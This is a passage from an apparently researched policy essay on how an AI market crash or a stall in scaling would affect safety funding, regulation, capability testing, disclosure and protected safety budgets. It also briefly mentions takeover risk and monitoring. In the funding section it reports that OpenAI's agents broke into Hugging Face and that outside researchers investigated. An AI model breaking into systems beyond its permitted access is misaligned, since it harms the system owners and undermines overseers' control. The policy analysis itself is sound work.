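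Recovery took about a decade. In the meantime, US health agencies supported Stanford's work on programs that diagnosed infections, and Carnegie Mellon University built a program that helped the computer maker DEC configure its orders. These "expert systems" became the basis of the 1980s boom. Japan began its Fifth Generation computer project in 1982. Britain responded the next year with the £350 million Alvey programme, and DARPA with an initiative that eventually spent about $1 billion.

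That boom ended in 1987, when cheaper general-purpose computers destroyed the roughly half-billion-dollar market for machines designed to run AI programs. DARPA cut funding for AI research again, and Japan ended its project in 1992 without reaching its main goals. Researchers still found money for machine learning, often under other names, but neural networks did not attract large-scale investment until after 2012. Research on neural networks continued in the meantime. Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs built networks that read handwritten cheques in the 1990s, and two other researchers published the LSTM in 1997.

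Both collapses support part of the complacency argument. Funders who felt misled by promises withdrew funding broadly, and some of the ideas behind the next boom developed while few outsiders were following the field. However, governments funded much of the research then. Private companies now fund most of it and can decide for themselves whether to continue.

During earlier AI slowdowns, AI safety was not yet a sizeable field and almost no AI law existed, so history doesn't show how either would fare in a new one. The AI work that continued often had a practical user, such as a hospital or a bank. Research on preventing a catastrophe has fewer natural customers, so it may depend more on long-term donors.

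### Whether a crash would open the way to restrictions

Some campaigners hope a crash would raise public concern about AI rather than lower it. *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* argues that AI executives would be short of money and too distracted to fight new restrictions, that journalists would turn against them, and that the public would be angry about the waste.

Supporters of this view accept that laws against superintelligence would become harder to pass, because fewer people would believe in it. They would instead work with artists, environmentalists and workers who already want to restrain AI companies. Their proposals include product liability, limits on compute and on collecting data from the web, and approval by independent auditors before a model goes on sale.

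Leicht agrees in *Bubble Politics* that a crash would weaken the industry politically. AI companies depend on government help with permits, energy and copyright, and falling share prices would strengthen everyone who had opposed that help. But he expects policies against catastrophic risk to lose credibility too, because they rest on the same belief in rapid AI progress. He fears that populist measures would replace more careful ones while the leading developers carried on, since their computing power is mostly paid for in advance.

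The disagreement is largely about whether rules written for other reasons would also make AI safer. Limits on data centres would help by reducing the number of chips available for a new method. Limits on collecting text could make AI less safe if they pushed developers away from language models and towards systems that are harder to monitor. Neither kind of limit would require a company to test whether its model can help someone build a biological weapon.

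Governments have passed lasting rules after past crashes. In Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*, the historian Margaret O'Mara cites Franklin Roosevelt's "regulatory guardrails" after the Great Depression. Many of those rules concerned banks and the sale of shares, which had just cost people their savings. An AI crash would, similarly, most naturally lead to rules about debt and what companies tell investors. The Regulatory Review's *Preparing for the AI Bubble* describes proposals by Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt Law School that are also meant to prevent an economic crisis.

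Public opposition may not require a crash. US voters were already rejecting data centres in November 2026, while the industry was still growing. A crash would also take money from supporters of regulation. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safety laws.

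Governments might also rescue the industry. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the US government could guarantee loans for AI infrastructure. She backed away from the idea after heavy criticism, and Sacks said there would be no federal bailout. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued that the government was already propping up AI companies with public money and looser rules.

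Pressure for a government rescue would depend on who lost money. Britain let investors in the railway boom of the 1840s take their losses because the major banks were unharmed. A fall in AI shares today would affect many more people. Seven technology companies made up over a third of the value of the main US share index in late 2025, and Constantin reports that Nvidia accounted for more than 15% of that year's US stock market gains. A government could attach safety conditions to its help, but it would have a financial interest in the companies it was supposed to restrain.

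### Who pays for independent safety work

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company called in METR and Redwood Research to investigate. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Redwood's money came from Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that such groups "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support" and that government safety institutes have struggled to keep staff.

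A few donors fund much of the AI safety field. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the backers of one research group. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Schmidt Sciences is funded by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. The Survival and Flourishing Fund relies on Jaan Tallinn, who led an early investment in Anthropic.

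These fortunes all have some connection to companies that now depend on AI, but public sources don't show how much of each fortune is still held in those companies' shares. Todd (2024), in *AI stocks could crash. And that could have implications for AI safety*, judged that many safety donors' wealth was fairly closely tied to AI shares.

The connection is about to become much stronger. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees would have about $370 billion for charity if both companies listed their shares. So far only Anthropic has done so. Giving away 10% of that money a year would provide about $37 billion, compared with the $2 billion Coefficient expects to give in 2026.

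Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Forbes estimated early in 2026 that each held about 1.8% of the company. If they still hold that much, their pledges come to about a tenth of its value:

| Anthropic's value | Worth of the founders' pledges | Giving at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| $380 billion (February 2026) | $38 billion | $3.8 billion |
| $2 trillion (November 2026 listing) | $202 billion | $20 billion |
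| $800 billion (after a 60% fall) | $81 billion | $8 billion |

Todd notes that Nvidia's shares fell 60% in 2022, so the last row is plausible. ChatGPT came out that same year, which shows that AI shares can crash without a slowdown in AI.

Even after such a fall, the pledges would be worth about twice as much as in February. The figures are probably too high, because issuing new shares dilutes the founders' stakes, and much of the money may go to other causes. About half of Coefficient's giving this year is for global health. A crash would hurt groups most if they had already hired staff expecting the larger sums.

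Something similar happened in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and charities lost grants that its foundation had promised. FTX's bankruptcy also led to demands that charities return some money they had already received. Donations from shares that Anthropic employees earned legitimately should not carry that second risk.

Funding could still fall at a bad time. The Next Web warns that a fall in AI shares would cut the budget for auditing AI just as the case for auditing grew stronger. *Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?*, a forum post about effective altruism, the charitable movement behind much of this funding, makes a similar point but also gives the main counterargument, that if shares fall because AI turns out to be less powerful than investors expected, there is less danger to guard against. That holds if the disappointment lasts, but if a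 plateau ends in a sudden advance, donors will have cut funding during the years when researchers could have prepared for it.

A fall in AI share prices would affect some groups more than others. METR refuses money from AI companies and their executives, which protects its independence, but its other donors may own AI shares. According to Transformer, groups that want to halt AI development, such as PauseAI, will probably receive little of Anthropic's new wealth. They would therefore lose less funding in a crash than the researchers who test models, and might be better placed to campaign while the industry was weak.

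## How safety plans should change if scaling bends

Governments, companies and donors have to make safety plans without knowing whether scaling will slow down, or in what way. Many plans assume that the most dangerous models will be those that took the most compute to train, that the public will see them soon after training ends, and that next year's models will work much like this year's. Each assumption could fail if scaling slows or breaks down.

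### Testing what models can do

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that compute is relatively easy to define, measure and verify. A high threshold also exempts small developers, because the largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. But training compute becomes a worse guide to danger as developers get more of their gains from inference.

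Training compute is also getting harder to count. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists questions that a law would have to settle, such as whether to include the compute that generated a model's training data. If a company uses 0.8 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model and 0.4 × 10^26 to generate the data, the model exceeds a threshold of 10^26 only if the law counts both.

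Ord suggests that regulators rely more on capability tests run with large inference budgets. The EU's AI Act leaves room for this because, according to the European Commission, it defines the models that need the most oversight by their capabilities, and training compute above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has those capabilities. Ord notes that California's law would not allow a switch to capability thresholds. He also considers keeping 10^26 FLOP as the main threshold and adding a lower one, such as 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to use a lot of inference. That would catch more of the dangerous models but make the rules harder to follow.

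Companies can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to comply with the AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code, companies define risk levels by what models can do, always including at least one level that their model has not reached, and estimate when their models will reach the next level. They also run light tests at set points, which can depend on inference compute, and keep a safety margin for abilities that the tests missed or that appear later.

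Such tests are most useful if growth moves to reinforcement learning or inference, or if ability suddenly jumps. They can be expensive. A test of 500 tasks that costs $1 per task at a normal inference budget would cost $500,000 at a thousand times that budget. Testers could save money by running only the most worrying tasks at the highest budget, but they might miss a danger they had not thought of.

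Ability tests are also a poor way to decide which models a law covers, and so who has to run the tests. They work better for deciding which safeguards a model needs. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a law applied only to models with known dangerous properties, companies would have a reason not to look for them. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have a federal standards centre write and update a definition of frontier models based on their capabilities. That definition could create the same problem unless the government tested the models itself.

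### Rules that apply to companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on the company instead of the model. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development last year, or plans to spend that much this year. The law would still apply if data ran out or growth moved to another input, because it counts spending on pretraining, reinforcement learning or anything new.

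This approach can also address dangers that don't come from any single model. For example, someone might steal the idea for a better algorithm, which would be especially valuable after a stall if the thief had access to unused chips. A company might also run hundreds of small models together, each below any compute threshold.

California lawmakers have adopted part of the idea in a law that combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes a plan for a self-regulatory body whose rules would bind every frontier developer, and says the US executive branch is considering such a body. Developers could appeal its decisions to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. Critics fear that the industry would control the body or that its rules would be stifling.

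A company-wide rule creates paperwork even for a developer whose models pose little danger, but a high spending threshold would limit how many developers are affected. In 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan counted only five to ten companies at the frontier in the United States. A developer might try to avoid the threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries, but Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat closely linked companies as one.

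They are more concerned that the rule would miss dangerous models from smaller developers. Byrnes expects a design that needs very little compute, and if someone found it, a group spending far less than $1 billion could build it. The rule therefore protects well against a jump only if it happens at a large company.

A slump could weaken it too. Suppose a company spends $1.5 billion in a boom year and cuts its budget to $800 million the next. The sample law still covers the company in the second year because of its first-year spending, but not in the third, even if it still has the same models and chips. Lawmakers could fix this by keeping a company covered for as long as it holds a model it developed while covered. A revenue threshold needs a similar fix.

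### Disclosing models that stay inside a company

A company can use a model for its own research long before selling it, or without ever selling it. Ord argues that developers should have to disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them in the near term.

Ball and Ramakrishnan describe how this could work. A developer would report at regular intervals, so nobody would have to decide whether an updated model counted as new. It would disclose whether it had found major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or using, and what tests it had run. It would also report any major decision likely to bring a large gain in ability or a substantial risk of severe harm.

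Existing commitments partly cover this. Anthropic has promised to publish analyses of some internal models within 30 days. Companies that follow the EU Code assess risks throughout development, but their full report to the EU's AI Office is due only before they put a model on the market. In it, they must explain how they use the model to develop or monitor other models, which could reveal that AI had begun to speed up research.

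Disclosure would help most when public progress appears to have stopped. If the best internal models had stopped improving too, a technical slowdown would be the most likely explanation. If they were still improving, the company might be holding them back for safety, saving them for its own use or lacking the chips to serve customers. Governments should react very differently to these possibilities.

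Publishing too much would help competitors, since just learning that a method works can save them years of trying others. Companies could give the details to a government in confidence and publish a summary. The government would then need staff who can understand the reports. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's chapter recommended that the AI Office have 100 staff in its safety unit and a separate team to follow technical trends. If a government lacked such staff, a company could choose easy tests, report the results honestly and still give officials the wrong impression.

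### Testing when the method changes

Tests at regular intervals can miss a jump in capability that comes just after one of them, so developers should run some tests when their methods change instead.

Companies that follow the EU Code must reassess their safety frameworks at least once a year, and sooner if they have reason to think the frameworks are no longer adequate. A material change in how they develop models is one such reason, but only if the company can reasonably foresee that the change will make the risks of at least one model unacceptable. A developer that underestimates a new method could therefore go without an early review.

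A stricter rule would require developers to run tests before giving any new method a large increase in compute, whatever they expected from it. In the earlier example, a company with plenty of chips scaled up a new method a thousandfold in nine months, in three tenfold steps. Testing every six months would check the method only once or twice in that period, while testing after each step would give the company three chances to stop. If each round of tests took two weeks, the scale-up would take about six weeks longer.

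Deciding what counts as a new method is difficult. Developers constantly make small changes, and Ball and Ramakrishnan consider it unworkable to require major disclosures for all of them. A developer could instead compare each large experiment with its existing scaling curve. It would run tests if a new method reached the same error with, for example, a tenth of the compute. It would also run them if a design change let the model do much more reasoning without writing it down, even if the error stayed the same.

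The comparison has to continue as the method scales up. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, so a method that passed unnoticed in a small experiment might trigger the rule in a larger one. The tests could still fail if they suited only language models, because a system that plans well but can't answer written questions might look harmless on most existing tests.

### Keeping track of available compute

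The size of a burst after a stall depends partly on how much compute companies can quickly give to a new method. Governments could require companies to report that amount. Caputo (2025) notes that regulators can tell which companies are scaling up pretraining by tracking the resources it takes. Reports of available compute would also cover chips that companies could switch to training later.

Counting only idle chips would miss most of the computing power a company could use for training, because it could also reassign chips that serve customers. A better record would show the largest training run each company could start within a month.

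These records would be most useful if data ran out or models stopped improving while companies kept building data centres. If chips or power were short, there would be little spare compute to record. Companies would worry about revealing their plans to competitors, and a detailed list of the largest data centres would also interest saboteurs.

The records should cover only the largest owners and users of compute. AI Impacts notes that monitoring training runs above 10^26 FLOP is much easier than monitoring all those above 10^20, and that monitoring above any fixed threshold gets harder as the world's supply of compute grows.

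A government could use records to estimate how much time it might have after a discovery, but to slow a developer down, it would also need the power to make the developer scale up in stages. Otherwise officials might learn that a dangerous training run was possible and be unable to do anything about it.

### Research and budgets that can survive a stall

Safety researchers can prepare for a change in AI design by working on methods that don't depend on how a system reasons, such as restricting its access to other computers and monitoring its actions. They can also test whether less general methods transfer to other designs. For example, a team that builds a probe for ordinary transformers could try it on looped models and a small world model before relying on it.

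Testing safety methods on systems that few people use would be valuable if pretraining gave way to a very different approach. But it would take time that researchers could use to improve chain-of-thought monitoring for models that millions of people use now. If language models continue to lead, much of the extra work will have been unnecessary. Even if they are replaced, the work may not help if their successor resembles none of the systems tested.

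Research that takes years needs funding that continues through bad years. The best-known attempt to protect a safety budget, OpenAI's promise of computing power for its superalignment team, failed even during a boom, so a public promise is probably not enough. A company could make a stronger commitment by putting money into a separate trust while revenue is high and letting independent trustees release it each year.

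The yearly budget could then be whichever is larger, a fixed minimum or a share of revenue:

safety budget = max(F, p × R)

F is the minimum, p is the share and R is revenue. If F is 5 and p is 5%, a company with revenue of 200 spends 10 on safety. If revenue falls to 80, the share would provide only 4, but the minimum keeps the budget at 5. Covering the minimum for four years would require 20 in the trust.

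That money would no longer be available for research or chips, and a company whose revenue was mostly committed to compute contracts could not set it aside all at once. Setting it aside would be easier after raising money from investors. For example, one per cent of the $79 billion that Anthropic expected from selling shares would be $790 million.

A protected budget guards against falling returns, whether the cause is scarce compute, a data shortage or a stall in useful ability. Managers could still defeat its purpose by relabelling ordinary product work as safety, so the trustees would need clear rules about what to fund. The company would also have to protect safety researchers' access to chips as well as their salaries, because they could do little if they couldn't run experiments.

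### Choosing without a forecast

One way to choose between proposals is to compare how each would perform in several possible futures. In the table, continued scaling means AI ability keeps improving at about the recent pace. A long plateau lasts for many years. In the last case, a new method suddenly ends the plateau.

| Proposal | Continued scaling | Long plateau | Plateau followed by a jump |
|---|---|---|---|
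| Ability tests for large developers, repeated when methods change | Useful, because new models keep arriving | Modest benefit and fairly low cost, mainly from retesting existing models | Very useful if the developer scales up in stages |
| Safety budget with a minimum set in advance | Small benefit, since revenue probably keeps the budget above the minimum | Very useful if revenue falls | Very useful, because experienced researchers are still there when the jump comes |
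| Records of compute that companies could redirect | Little benefit while companies use nearly all their chips | Some cost and almost no benefit | Useful if governments can act on them |

The tests and the protected budget work at least tolerably well in all three futures. Keeping records of compute is a bet on a plateau followed by a jump, though it may cost little. If the records cost 1 unit a year and would prevent 50 units of harm in the year of a jump, they are worth keeping when the yearly chance of a jump is more than 2%. Putting nearly every safety researcher on chain-of-thought monitoring would be a bet on continued scaling that does much more damage if it fails, because people can't learn a new field quickly.

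Plans should also change as evidence arrives. Under the EU Code, companies should describe the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate their case for a model's safety. Governments and donors could write down similar conditions for their own plans early, which would make it harder to explain away the evidence later. For instance, a donor might decide in advance to move money towards other designs if several developers stopped basing their best systems on pretrained language models.

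### Whether fast progress deserves priority

The main objection to hedging is that few people work on AI safety, and dividing them among plans for several futures could leave every project too small. If dangerous AI is coming soon, governments and new researchers will have less time to help, so each person already in the field matters more. The risk is probably also higher if AI becomes dangerous soon. Plans for the next two years are also easier to get right than plans for a later world that may be very different.

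Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) accepts much of this but argues that longer timelines have advantages for safety work. It compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The 2035 case allows for slower progress or a brief collapse in AI investment after current methods reach their limits. People would have time to start organisations, train researchers and learn which problems matter most.

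The money and people available for safety work can also grow in the meantime. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which funds much AI safety work, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. If that continued, its resources would grow two to six times over the eight years from 2027 to 2035. But the community could shrink or lose interest, and other people might solve the most important problems first.

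Forethought adds that the value of preventing an AI takeover depends on how well the future would otherwise go. It very roughly estimates that this value is 30% to 50% higher in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, mainly because very fast progress makes it more likely that a few people seize power. Reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as reducing it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

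Those figures leave out how likely each case is. For someone who thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, the required reduction doubles to between 2.6 and 3 points. Strong evidence of a lasting slowdown should therefore shift some effort towards later dates. The value estimates are fragile, and Forethought says making them on a different day could have changed which case ranked higher.

Its advice differs by role. Experienced researchers and policy experts who can start immediately should probably focus on the nearer dates, while donors should plan for dates closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. This partly answers the objection, because a donor who pays to train new researchers takes no one away from urgent work.

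How much hedging costs also depends on how quickly extra people stop being useful. Suppose ten researchers can work on either fast or slow progress, results grow with the square root of team size, and work on fast progress is worth twice as much after allowing for its likelihood. If all ten work on fast progress, the total value is

2 × √10 ≈ 6.3

If two of them work on slow progress instead, it is

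2 × √8 + √2 ≈ 7.1

Splitting people between the two scenarios does better even though fast progress deserves more weight. In this example, assigning all ten people to prepare for fast progress would be right only if a project to prepare for slow progress needed at least seven of them to achieve anything. The objection is therefore strongest for large projects that are useless until nearly complete.

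Some research keeps its value even if capable AI arrives before people finish it. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people could hand an incomplete research programme to capable AI systems, which would otherwise have to rely more on their own judgement about what to study. This applies even to ideas that would take people decades to finish. The handover works only if the systems are trustworthy enough to do the research, or if people can check the results.

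A plateau followed by a jump doesn't clearly support either side of the debate. Forethought expects the final stage of progress to be slower if dangerous AI arrives later, but unused chips and a new method could make that stage fast even after a long wait. Donors would have years to prepare, but researchers might have only months to use those preparations. Security, emergency plans and tests that work on unfamiliar systems are good places to start because they would be useful both in that future and if dangerous AI arrives soon.
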